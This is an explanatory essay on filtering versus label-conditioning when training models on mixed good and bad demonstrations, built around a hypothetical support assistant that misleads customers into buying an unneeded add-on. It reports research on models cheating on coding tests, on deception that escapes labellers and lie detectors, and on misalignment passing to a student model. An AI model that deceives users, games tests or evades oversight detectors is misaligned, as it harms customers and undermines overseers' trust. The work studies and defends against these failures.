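# Learning from mixed aligned and misaligned demonstrations: filtering the bad examples or labelling them

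## Learning from good and bad examples together

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded behaviour. The recordings usually vary in quality. A language model learns from documents written by all sorts of people, and a robot may learn from both skilled and clumsy operators. A developer who wants the model to reproduce only the good behaviour has two common options. Filtering removes the bad examples before training. Conditional training, or conditioning, keeps them but labels every example, so that the developer can later ask the trained model for the good kind.

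*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes a customer-support chat assistant trained on good and bad examples together. The study covers its use at a Fortune 500 software company, with data on 3 million chats by 5,172 human agents. The firm that built the assistant started from a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and trained it further on customer conversations. The conversations were labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent had resolved the problem and how long the chat took, and with whether the company considered the agent a "top" performer.

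Suppose that some of the agents mislead customers. (This part is invented, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe differences in skill, not in honesty.) A customer who has already said that she has the premium edition of the company's software writes that she cannot track her employees' hours during business trips. Customers with the standard edition have to upgrade to do this, but the premium edition includes remote timekeeping. An honest agent therefore looks for a fault, while a misleading one sells her an add-on that she does not need. The developer has 10,000 transcripts from both kinds of agent and wants an assistant that answers as the honest ones do.

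Each transcript is a demonstration, a recorded example of behaviour that a model learns to imitate. In other settings, a demonstration may be a document or the path of a robot arm. An aligned demonstration shows behaviour that the developer wants once the model is in use, and a misaligned one shows behaviour that the developer does not want. A quality label records how good a demonstration is. It can be a score, a phrase or just "good" or "bad", and it can apply to a whole transcript or a single reply.

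### Why plain imitation reproduces the mixture

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation. Write s for the situation and a for the action. In the support example s is the whole conversation so far and a is the agent's next reply. A network π with adjustable parameters θ gives every possible reply a probability π_θ(a|s), and training adjusts θ to make this sum as large as possible over all recorded pairs of situation and reply:

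Σ_i log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

Nothing in the sum refers to honesty. For any one situation it is largest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, then, behaviour cloning arrives at p(a|s), the distribution of replies that the recorded agents actually gave. That distribution has two parts:

p(a|s) = p(good|s) p(a|s,good) + p(bad|s) p(a|s,bad)

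Here p(good|s) is the share of aligned demonstrations among those that reach situation s, and p(bad|s) is the remaining share. The term p(a|s,good) is how often aligned demonstrations that reach s continue with reply a, and p(a|s,bad) is the same frequency for misaligned ones. The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any division of the data into two groups, whether or not the labels are sensible.

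Let a be the sales pitch for the unneeded add-on, and let 8,000 of the transcripts come from honest agents and 2,000 from misleading ones. The company in the study assigned chats by whoever was free, without screening, so the customer's question gives no hint of which kind of agent will answer. For the first reply, p(good|s) is therefore 0.8 and p(bad|s) is 0.2. Suppose that honest agents make the pitch by mistake in 5% of such chats and misleading agents make it in 90%. Then

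p(a|s) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22

and the cloned assistant pitches the add-on to 22% of these customers, more than four times the honest rate.

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 apply to one situation and change as the conversation goes on. Suppose the agent has made the pitch and the customer asks whether she really needs the add-on. Of the transcripts that reach this point, 0.18/0.22, or 82%, come from misleading agents. If both kinds of agent repeat the pitch at the same rates as before, the cloned probability is now 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.05, so one bad reply has raised the probability of another from 22% to about 75%. The effect is the same whether the assistant produced the first bad reply or took over the chat from a human colleague who did. Having the assistant always give its single most probable reply does not help, since that rule would suppress the pitch where its probability is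 22% and guarantee it where the probability is 75%.

Language models show a similar dependence on what came before. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) used an automated classifier to score text for toxicity (rude or abusive language) on a scale from 0 to 1. About 4.3% of the documents in the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.5 or higher. They drew 25 samples at a time from GPT-2 and counted how often at least one scored that high. This happened 33% of the time with no prompt, 48% when the samples continued a non-toxic half-sentence and 88% when they continued a toxic one. Shifting weights would produce that jump, though this is only a loose test of the explanation. In the sentences used to make the prompts, the toxicity of the first and second halves was slightly negatively correlated, so GPT-2 was not just repeating how those sentences continued.

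### Two uses of the same labels

Both remedies try to get rid of the second term of the formula and leave p(a|s,good).

In filtering, only the demonstrations with a good label go into training, which in the example means 8,000 transcripts. The developer trains the network exactly as in behaviour cloning, with the sum restricted to those demonstrations:

Σ_{i: y_i = good} log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

where y_i is the quality label of example i. At deployment the network receives the conversation and nothing else. If the labels are scores, the developer also has to choose a threshold, and that choice decides how much data survives. A softer version keeps the bad demonstrations in the set and cuts their share of the training loss, the quantity that training makes small.

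In conditional training all 10,000 transcripts go in, and the label becomes part of the network's input:

Σ_i log π_θ(a_i | s_i, y_i)

The network learns to predict honest replies when the label is "good" and misleading ones when it is "bad". At deployment, the developer gives the network the conversation and the label "good". For a language model, the label can be a control token, which is a special token in the input. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used one such token for good text and another for bad.

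With perfect labels and unlimited data, the two methods would produce the same assistant. It would make the pitch 5% of the time on the first reply and 5% of the time on the second, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes and neither method corrects them. Real datasets are limited, so the methods give different results. The 2,000 misleading transcripts also contain product names, customers' ways of describing faults and many good replies from before the pitch. Filtering out whole transcripts discards all of this. Conditional training can use it, since the same parameters process every example whatever its label. But the network then also learns how misleading agents talk, and changing the label is enough to make it talk that way.

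A trained model's aligned mode is its behaviour under the good label, or on its ordinary input if it has no labels. Its misaligned mode is its behaviour under the bad label, or under another cue with the same effect.

Developers can combine the methods. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied learned from conversations labelled by outcome, which resembles conditioning. Its builders also trained it specifically on text from top performers, which is closer to filtering.

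### Where conditioning came from

Conditioning on labels developed in two fields in 2019. In language modelling, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text with a control code at the start of every sequence. While an ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x, CTRL learned p(x|c), the probability of x given its code c. The codes came from structure that the text already had, such as the website or Reddit forum of origin and, for Amazon reviews, the star rating. Given the review code with "Rating: 5.0", the model wrote praise for a hair product; with "Rating: 1.0", it wrote a complaint about a flimsy case. The stars are a rating of the product, not the review, and Keskar and colleagues presented the codes as a way to control style and content. Conditional training changes this scheme only by using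 a code that grades the text itself.

The other source was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Conventional methods often predict the reward that an action will bring. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input instead. The agent receives a command to obtain a given reward within a given time, and supervised training on its own past teaches it which actions went with which outcomes. Even a poor episode is a correct demonstration of how to obtain the reward it produced. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) presented a closely related algorithm at the same time, and described actions with mediocre results as "optimal" supervision for a mediocre policy. Ordinary imitation, by contrast, needs data from near-optimal experts. Their method worked substantially better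 when the reward multiplied the signals in the network's intermediate layers, a design meant to ensure that the reward affected the output, than when the reward was just another input alongside the situation. It still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement-learning algorithms of the day.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned Schmidhuber's proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. In a small world with few situations and actions, the agent learns the probability of each action by counting. Among all recorded stretches that start in situation s, last the commanded number of steps and earn the commanded reward, the probability of action a is the fraction that begin with a. This is p(a|s,good) with an amount of reward and a time limit replacing "good". In their four-state illustration, the command "reward 2 in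 one step" selects one action from the starting state, "reward 1 in one step" selects another, and "reward 1 in two steps" selects the first again. In larger worlds, most combinations of situation and command never occur in the data, so the agent needs a neural network that generalises instead of counting.

Their algorithm already did some filtering, since it trained only on the best episodes so far. Srivastava and colleagues warned that the finished agent might therefore not reliably obey commands for low rewards, and Schmidhuber likewise listed this as a risk of deleting poor trials. This is a small defect in a video game, but it could be the main benefit of filtering for a developer whose bad demonstrations show agents deceiving customers. Later work, such as *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), applied reward conditioning to the network design that language models use.

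Gehman and colleagues had already tried both uses of labels on the same language model. They further trained two versions of GPT-2, each on about 150,000 web documents. One version learned only from non-toxic documents. The other learned from a random sample in which each document began with a token marking it as toxic or non-toxic, and they gave this version the non-toxic token when it generated text. The figures below show the share of cases in which at least one of 25 samples was toxic.

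| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text only | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further training with toxicity tokens | 26% | 44% | 84% |

Filtering worked much better than conditioning, but the comparison put conditioning at a disadvantage. GPT-2 had already trained on about eight million documents without label tokens, and it had only a brief second round of training to learn what the tokens meant. The two versions also trained on different selections of documents, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the method. Filtering was applied only after GPT-2 had already trained on toxic text, and the filtered version still produced some toxic text in most of its trials with toxic prompts.

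A toxicity rate from one small model is not enough for a developer to choose between filtering and conditioning. The developer also needs to know which method produces better behaviour from the same data and labels, and how much ability the model loses under each, since filtering discards material and conditioning makes one network learn two kinds of behaviour. Two other questions are whether the aligned behaviour carries over to situations that no demonstration covered, such as a question about a product the company launched after the last transcript, and whether a user can still elicit the misaligned behaviour after training by supplying the bad label or finding a conversation that has the same effect.

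## Where quality labels come from and what labelling errors do

Filtering and conditional training both need a labeller to mark which demonstrations are good. The formulas above use p(a|s, good), but a network can only learn p(a|s, *labelled* good). These distributions differ wherever the labeller made mistakes, and some kinds of mistake do much more damage than others.

### Sources of labels

In video games and simulated control, the label is usually the reward that an episode earned, as in the work of Schmidhuber and of Srivastava and colleagues. Robot developers can also use an advantage estimate, which compares an action with what the robot would usually do in the same situation. The support company can use its outcome records. These labels are easy to obtain, but they measure only the outcome, so a customer who buys an add-on she does not need and leaves satisfied counts as a success.

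Human raters can judge both honesty and results, but they are slow, so a large project may rest on very few ratings. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections into 51.4 million web documents before training language models on them. Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample reflections. They used these reviews to tune the prompt of a judge model, Kimi K2.5, which then helped to choose the model that wrote the reflections. Over about 50 revisions of the prompt, agreement between the judge and the reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. By then, they agreed on whether to accept or reject a reflection about 80% of the time. Running the same prompt twice could shift kappa by about 0.13, and Minder and colleagues call the figures illustrative because the reviews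 were still changing during the tuning.

Classifiers are cheap enough to score every document. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied a common recipe, which trains a classifier to tell a small, trusted reference collection from raw web text and keeps the highest-scoring web documents. An ideal classifier would give document x the score

p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

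where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of x in the reference collection and in the web text. A document can therefore score highly by being unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not very typical of the reference collection. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective data. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but with most reference collections, strict selection made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. The recipe worked mainly by removing junk. If the support company trained such a classifier on its top performers' chats, high scores would go to whatever set those chats apart, which could be honesty or a habit of using the customer's first name.

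The company's "top performer" mark is a different kind of label because it depends on who produced the demonstration. It is crude, since honest agents also make mistakes, but it can carry information that no reader could find in the text. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was a wolf, the share of the second copy's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under its default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on, and it largely disappeared when the system prompt at testing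 differed from the one in training.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) separates the source of the text from the teacher, the model whose behaviour a student model learns to match. Misalignment followed the teacher, and the text mainly controlled how much of it transferred to the student. An aligned teacher could realign a misaligned student using data that matched what had originally misaligned it. This is a reason to record where demonstrations came from, though a support transcript has no separate teacher to supply the training signal.

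### Grades, units and marks

A label can be binary or graded. Grades preserve more information, and conditional training can use them without the threshold that filtering needs. Minder and colleagues used an existing classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and treated grade 3 and above as harmful. Those grades made up 4.7% of the distinct documents. Another 8.2% had grade 2, so lowering the threshold by one grade would have nearly tripled the flagged share.

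The right threshold for flagging a document depends on what happens to it afterwards. Minder and colleagues set theirs low because a false alarm only added a reflection to harmless text, while a missed document received no reflection. Filtering removes each falsely flagged document from training, while conditioning keeps it but trains the network to treat it as an example of bad behaviour.

The developer also chooses how much text each label covers. Suppose a misleading agent writes ten replies and only the sixth is a lie. A single label on the transcript marks all ten as bad, while labelling each reply separately marks only the sixth. Korbak and colleagues likewise attached their label tokens to segments of a document. The smallest unit is the ordinary token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two ways of filtering at that level in *Shaping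 capabilities with token-level data filtering*. With loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token as context but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, the model isn't trained to predict the token either, and a placeholder replaces it so that the model never reads it.

One study compared filtering tokens with filtering documents, using medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. It aimed to produce models that were ignorant of medicine but competent in biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

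The conditional training described so far uses two-sided labelling, which gives every demonstration a good or a bad label. In one-sided labelling, the developer marks only the bad demonstrations and deploys the model without the mark. This is convenient because ordinary input already elicits the aligned mode and nobody has to certify the good data. But the unmarked data then mixes demonstrations that a reviewer approved with ones that nobody checked. Two-sided labels can separate the two if the developer gives the good label only to demonstrations they are confident about and leaves doubtful ones unlabelled.

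### A worked example of labelling errors

In a hypothetical new batch of 10,000 support transcripts, 10% are misleading. The labeller misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Misleading | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,750 | 1,250 | 10,000 |

The good set is 200/8,750, or 2.3%, misleading. The bad set is 450/1,250, or 36%, honest.

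The missed transcripts harm both methods in the same way. Write ε for the misleading share of the good set. If the errors are random, then for the first reply both methods aim at

p(a|s,labelled good) = (1 − ε) p(a|s,good) + ε p(a|s,bad)

With the earlier pitch rates of 5% for honest agents and 90% for misleading ones, the assistant pitches the unneeded add-on to 6.9% of customers. The rate would be 5% with perfect labels and 13.5% with no labels. As in plain imitation, one bad reply makes the next more likely. After a first pitch, the probability of another is 30%, compared with 5% with perfect labels.

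Filtering discards the 450 honest transcripts that were wrongly flagged as bad. Conditional training keeps them under the bad label, so the model produces the pitch 59% of the time under that label instead of 90%. With random errors and unlimited data, this would not change behaviour under the good label, but a real network has a smaller difference between the labels to learn from. If the false alarms are concentrated in chats about refunds, for example, the good label also loses most of its examples of honest refund advice.

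The same labeller's bad labels are less reliable when bad behaviour is rare. If only 1% of the transcripts were misleading, 86% of those it labelled bad would be honest.

### Errors in real classifiers

Minder and colleagues audited their classifier by having another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, regrade a sample of the flagged documents. Of the 975 documents that the classifier had graded severe, Opus graded 2.7% severe and 61% benign (grade 0 or 1). Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, lists of piracy keywords, search-engine spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. Opus also lowered the grade of 85% of the documents at grade 3 and 98% of those at grade 4.

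The 2.7% refers to the exact grade. A document moved from 5 to 3 would still count as harmful under the project's threshold, so the error rate for deciding whether a document is harmful is lower than that figure suggests. A developer who filtered with these labels would still discard a lot of harmless text. The audit covered only documents at grade 3 or above, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed, and those are the errors that harm both methods.

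Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by randomly flipping their classifier's labels and training a series of models at each level of noise. Before any flipping, the classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Small increases above that rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. To compensate for errors, they lowered the classifier's threshold until it caught nearly all the medical text, along with much harmless text. Given enough training, the models came closer to the goal of losing medical knowledge while keeping the rest. They also became worse at everything, because they had less text to learn from.

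Mistakes in a classifier's training examples did less harm. When Rathi and Radford trained a classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, it was only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens. They also trained a large classifier on the output of a much smaller, weaker one. The large classifier became better than the small one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents.

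It is unclear how much of this carries over from medicine to misbehaviour, although Rathi and Radford expect it to. A classifier can recognise "insert the catheter" as medical from the phrase alone. But to judge whether "You will need the add-on" is false, it has to check the rest of the conversation, because the claim is true for a customer with the standard edition and false for one with the premium edition.

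Missed examples might also matter more as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models got larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with model size, but they also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few samples the filter misses. Their largest model was far too small to settle the question.

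Shilov and colleagues tested a method that tolerates some bad examples going unlabelled. Examples labelled bad can change only a small reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled bad examples tend to change mostly the same part. In a test that tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. In a second test, which tried to remove biology, the model did about as well on general text as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. The models had at most 254 million parameters, and both tests removed knowledge, not a tendency to deceive.

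### Demonstrations that deceive the labeller

The errors in the worked example have so far been random, but skilful deception produces systematic ones. Suppose the company's reviewers catch clumsy lies and miss skilful ones. The 200 misleading transcripts in the good set are then those in which the customer thanked the agent and the reviewer noticed nothing, so "good" means only that the reviewer approved the transcript. Filtering removes the clumsy lies and leaves the skilful ones in the training data. Conditioning labels the clumsy lies bad and the skilful ones good, so the difference between the labels partly reflects whether the agent was caught.

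These errors can also cluster by subject, so a low average error rate can hide a high rate on one subject. Suppose the reviewers do not understand the rules for transferring licences, which 350 of the 8,750 "good" transcripts cover, and all 200 misleading transcripts are among those 350. The good set as a whole is still 2.3% misleading, but the transcripts on licence transfers are 57% misleading. At the same pitch rates, the assistant would pitch the add-on to 54% of customers asking about licence transfers.

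*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) models a labeller of this kind, who chooses between a truthful and a deceptive response. The probability of choosing the truth is

exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d))

where R_t and R_d are the labeller's rewards for the truthful and the deceptive response. The truth earns 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The labeller therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie the paper gives 5%, but its rewards work out at 12%, the figure in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). These preferences are assumptions, not measurements of real labellers.

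The lie detector in the 2026 paper is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, so it can use evidence that isn't in the text. If it flags a share d of the lies, the labeller prefers the lie with probability 0.73(1 − d) + 0.12d, which falls below one half once d passes about 0.38. At d = 0.9, the labeller prefers the lie only 18% of the time, but undetected lies, which are a tenth of all lies, make up 40% of the lies it prefers. Training on such labels can therefore favour either honesty or lies that the detector misses, the two outcomes in the 2025 paper's title.

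More labelling works well against random mistakes. If a second reviewer with the same error rates independently checked the 8,750 "good" transcripts, the misleading share would fall from 2.3% to about 0.5%, but about 430 more honest transcripts would be wrongly rejected. If the second reviewer believes the same lie as the first, the extra check achieves nothing. The company would then need evidence from outside the conversation, such as account records that show which edition the customer owned.

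Correct labels can also cover too little of the demonstration. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that solved coding problems under a prompt encouraging it to cheat on the tests. The researchers kept only the 146 solutions that did not cheat, checked many of them by hand, and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less, but every model cheated more than it did when the prompt was kept in training. The labels covered only the final answers, but the models also learned to imitate the reasoning before them. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Labelling the reasoning separately might have helped, but the researchers had not yet tried training on the answers alone.

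## What filtering and conditioning each learn

Filtering and conditional training learn the same behaviour, p(a|s,good), wherever good examples exist, if both use the same labels, unlimited data and a flexible enough network. This is true even if some labels are wrong, because "good" means "labelled good". Labelling errors still change what a model learns, but a bad example mislabelled as good harms both methods alike.

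### Why the two methods agree

With unlimited data, the filtering sum becomes an average over situations and replies:

Σ_s p(s,good) Σ_a p(a|s,good) log π_θ(a|s)

p(s,good) is the share of all examples that show situation s and carry the good label. As in plain imitation, the inner sum for each situation is largest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, by Gibbs' inequality. A flexible enough network can reach that maximum in every situation at once, so filtering learns p(a|s,good).

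Conditional training has one such sum for each label:

Σ_s p(s,good) Σ_a p(a|s,good) log π_θ(a|s,good) + Σ_s p(s,bad) Σ_a p(a|s,bad) log π_θ(a|s,bad)

The first term is the filtering objective, except that the network also receives the label "good" as input. This label is constant in the first term, so it adds no information. If the network can change its output under one label without affecting its output under the other, the bad examples don't influence the good-label output, which again becomes p(a|s,good).

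With graded labels, filtering and conditioning produce the same behaviour only if they select the same grades. A model trained only on demonstrations scoring 7 or more learns the average behaviour of that group, while a conditional model asked for a score of 9 produces the behaviour of only the demonstrations that scored 9.

### Where the agreement breaks down

In a real network, the same parameters produce the output under both labels, and limited data may not fully separate the two. If the support assistant's output under "good" is 90% p(a|s,good) and 10% p(a|s), the unlabelled mixture, it pitches the unneeded add-on in 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.22, or 6.7%, of first replies, compared with 5% for a filtered assistant that has enough data. Whether the extra transcripts help more than this mixing hurts depends on the data and the network.

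The methods can also differ where no good example exists. If only misleading agents handled chats about a newly launched product, p(s,good) is zero for those chats, so they drop out of the good-label part of both objectives. The assistant's behaviour in such chats then depends on how the network generalises. A filtered network can only extend what honest agents did with other products. A conditional network has also trained on the bad-labelled chats, so it might combine their facts about the new product with the honesty it learned elsewhere. It might also repeat the sales pitch, because it has seen nothing else in such chats.

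Filtering and conditioning also differ when single replies are labelled, because a good reply can follow a bad one. Suppose an agent lies about the add-on, and a colleague takes over the chat and corrects it. A filter that discards the whole transcript, or deletes the lie from it, loses an example of how to recover. Loss masking, which Rathi and Radford tried on single tokens, keeps the lie as context and trains only on the correction, much as conditional training does.

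Even then, control tokens can make deployment differ from training. In training, a correctly labelled lie always follows a bad token. If the deployed assistant lies by mistake, its lie follows a good token, a sequence that appeared in training only in mislabelled examples.

The agreement between filtering and conditional training covers only behaviour under the good label. Conditional training also teaches the network to behave in a misaligned way under the bad label.

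### How far a good label moves the model

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change from plain imitation:

p(a|s,good) = p(a|s) p(good|s,a) / p(good|s)

The factor p(good|s,a) is the chance that reply a earns a good label in situation s, and p(good|s) is the average of that chance over the recorded replies. Suppose that in one situation agents give an honest reply 30% of the time, a deceptive reply 40% of the time, and a hedging reply, which neither recommends nor rules out the add-on, 30% of the time. Reviewers approve honest replies with probability 0.9, hedging replies with probability 0.5, and deceptive replies with probability 0.05. The last column of the table below applies to guidance, a stronger version of conditioning.

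| Reply | p(a\|s) | p(good\|s,a) | Product | p(a\|s,good) | Guidance with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Hedging | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Deceptive | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The products add up to 0.44, which is p(good|s), and dividing each product by 0.44 gives p(a|s,good). Deception falls from 40% to about 5% but doesn't disappear, because reviewers approve one deceptive reply in 20. Hedging becomes slightly more common than it was in the data because its approval rate of 0.5 is above the average of 0.44.

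The rule also limits how much more common a rare good reply can become. Since p(good|s,a) cannot exceed 1, no reply can become more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3, times as common as before. If agents give an unusually clear explanation in one chat out of 1,000, the trained assistant will give it in at most 2.3 chats out of 1,000, however good the explanation is.

### Guidance

Guidance strengthens the effect of the label by raising its factor to a power w. The probability of a reply becomes proportional to

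p(a|s) p(good|s,a)^w

Setting w = 0 gives plain imitation, and w = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. With w = 2, the products in the example are 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243, 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 and 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.76, 0.24 and 0.003, so deception falls from one reply in 22 at w = 1 to about one in 319.

The developer doesn't need a separate model of p(good|s,a). By Bayes' rule, that factor is proportional to p(a|s,good)/p(a|s), so the network's outputs with and without the label are enough:

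log p(a|s) + w [log p(a|s,good) − log p(a|s)]

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to predict actions both with and without the label by hiding the label in a tenth of the training examples. The network generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. At each step it computes one direction with the label and one without, and guidance moves the action further along the difference between them. The developer can change the guidance weight w after training, but must retrain to change a filter's threshold. A developer who has filtered can still use guidance by training a second model on all the data to supply p(a|s).

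An action's advantage is the extra reward it brings compared with the usual behaviour in the same situation. Frans and colleagues proved that if the chance of a good label rises with the advantage, the guided model earns at least as much reward on average as plain imitation, for any w of zero or more. The proof assumes that the developer knows the true advantages and samples exactly from the guided distribution. It doesn't show that w = 2 is better than w = 1, because it only compares guidance with plain imitation. A larger w also takes the model further from the behaviour in the data.

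The condition fails if reviewers miss skilful lies. Suppose they approve 60% of honest replies, 50% of hedging ones and 80% of deceptive ones. Ordinary conditioning then raises the share of deceptive replies from 40% to 49%, and guidance with w = 2 raises it to 58%.

In theory, w has no effect when the situation and the action fully determine the label, because the chance of a good label is then either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues used labels of this kind, marking an action good if its estimated advantage was zero or higher, and still found that changing w could improve results. A trained network probably blurs the line between good and bad actions, so a larger w could sharpen it. In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined guidance with good/bad advantage labels to train robots on tasks such as folding laundry.

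### The optimisation problem behind imitating success

Filtering and conditioning both copy actions that came with a good label, without searching for better ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this copying exactly solves a specific optimisation problem. The analysis applies whenever each recorded trajectory ends in success or failure and a model imitates the successful ones. In this setting, p(good|s,a) is the probability of eventual success if an agent takes action a in situation s and then continues as the recorded agents did.

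The problem is to find the behaviour with the greatest average advantage, measured in the situations that the recorded agents reached, without moving too far from what those agents did. Russo measures the distance between a new behaviour π and the recorded one with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(s) = Σ_a (π(a|s) − p(a|s))² / p(a|s)

Because of the division by p(a|s), putting much probability on actions that were rare in the data increases the distance much more than dropping a common action does. The limit applies to the sum of these distances over situations, weighted by how often successful trajectories visited each one.

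In other methods of this type, the developer chooses how far the model may move. Here the data fix the limit, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = Var[p(good|s,a)] / p(good|s)²

The variance is taken over the recorded agents' actions. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects the chance of success, and zero when all the agents' actions are equally likely to succeed.

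Russo also proves that three quantities are equal in every situation: the action-influence, the distance the model moves, and the relative gain in the chance of success from changing the next action. In the support example, success can mean that the reviewer approves a single reply. The approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 then have a variance of 0.125 under the recorded frequencies, and dividing by 0.44² gives an action-influence of 0.65. The chi-squared distance between p(a|s,good) and p(a|s) is also 0.65. The approval rate rises from 44% to 72.5%, a relative gain of 65%.

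Exact imitation of success therefore never lowers the chance of success in any situation. Before deployment, a developer can also use the equality as a check by comparing the trained model's probabilities with those of a plain imitation model on the successful trajectories. If they are nearly the same, training has achieved little.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Success has to be possible from every situation, even if it is very unlikely.
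- If several people produced the data, the situation has to include the full history. The support example meets this condition because s is the whole conversation so far.
- The model has to reproduce p(a|s,good) exactly, which takes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

Russo relaxes only the last assumption. If the trained model's loss on successful trajectories exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from the ideal by at most √(MΔ/2). The factor M accounts for differences between the situations the ideal model reaches and those in the successful recordings. M equals 1 when each action determines the next situation, as when a language model writes a text by itself. With M = 1, an excess loss of 0.02 per trajectory could change the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. M can be larger in a support chat because the customer's replies are unpredictable.

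In one of Russo's failure cases, the recorded agents choose equally often between two actions, which succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Always choosing the better action would raise the success rate from 0.5 to 0.505. Imitating the successful trajectories raises it only to 0.50005, because they contain almost the same mixture of actions as the unsuccessful ones.

Performance can get worse if the label measures something other than what the developer wants. The gain from such a label, compared with the gain from a faithful one, is

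√(I_label / I_true) × correlation

The term under the root compares how strongly the choice of action affects the label with how strongly it affects the true goal. The correlation is between an action's advantage for the label and its advantage for the true goal. An imperfect label can therefore do better than a faithful one if the choice of action affects it more strongly. If the correlation is negative, training makes the model worse than plain imitation would, as happened with the skilful lies.

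A reward threshold can do better or worse than plain imitation, depending on how high it is. Russo considers 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with rewards that are often near 0 or near 1, and the other reliably gives about 0.9. The recorded behaviour chooses all of them equally often. If a yes/no label marks each episode good with probability equal to its reward, imitating only the episodes marked good raises the share of the best action from 1% to only about 1.8%. Moderately high thresholds work much better, because the best action nearly always passes them and the others often fail. But if the threshold is too high, the episodes that pass come mostly from the other 99 actions, and the average reward falls below that of plain imitation.

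### When high reward selects luck

In a smaller example of this, an agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5. Suppose the recorded agents choose each option half the time.

| Episodes the model imitates | Share of gambles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
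| All | 50% | −1.25 |
| Payoff above 0 | 9% | 0.59 |
| Payoff of 10 | 100% | −3.5 |
| Payoff of 1 | 0% | 1 |

A developer who asks for the highest recorded payoff gets an agent that always gambles, because every episode with a payoff of 10 was a gamble and the losing gambles carry other labels. More data doesn't help, since the figures in the table are already for unlimited data. Russo's theorem still holds, because the chance of winning 10 has doubled from 5% to 10%. But raising that chance was the wrong goal, and the average payoff has fallen.

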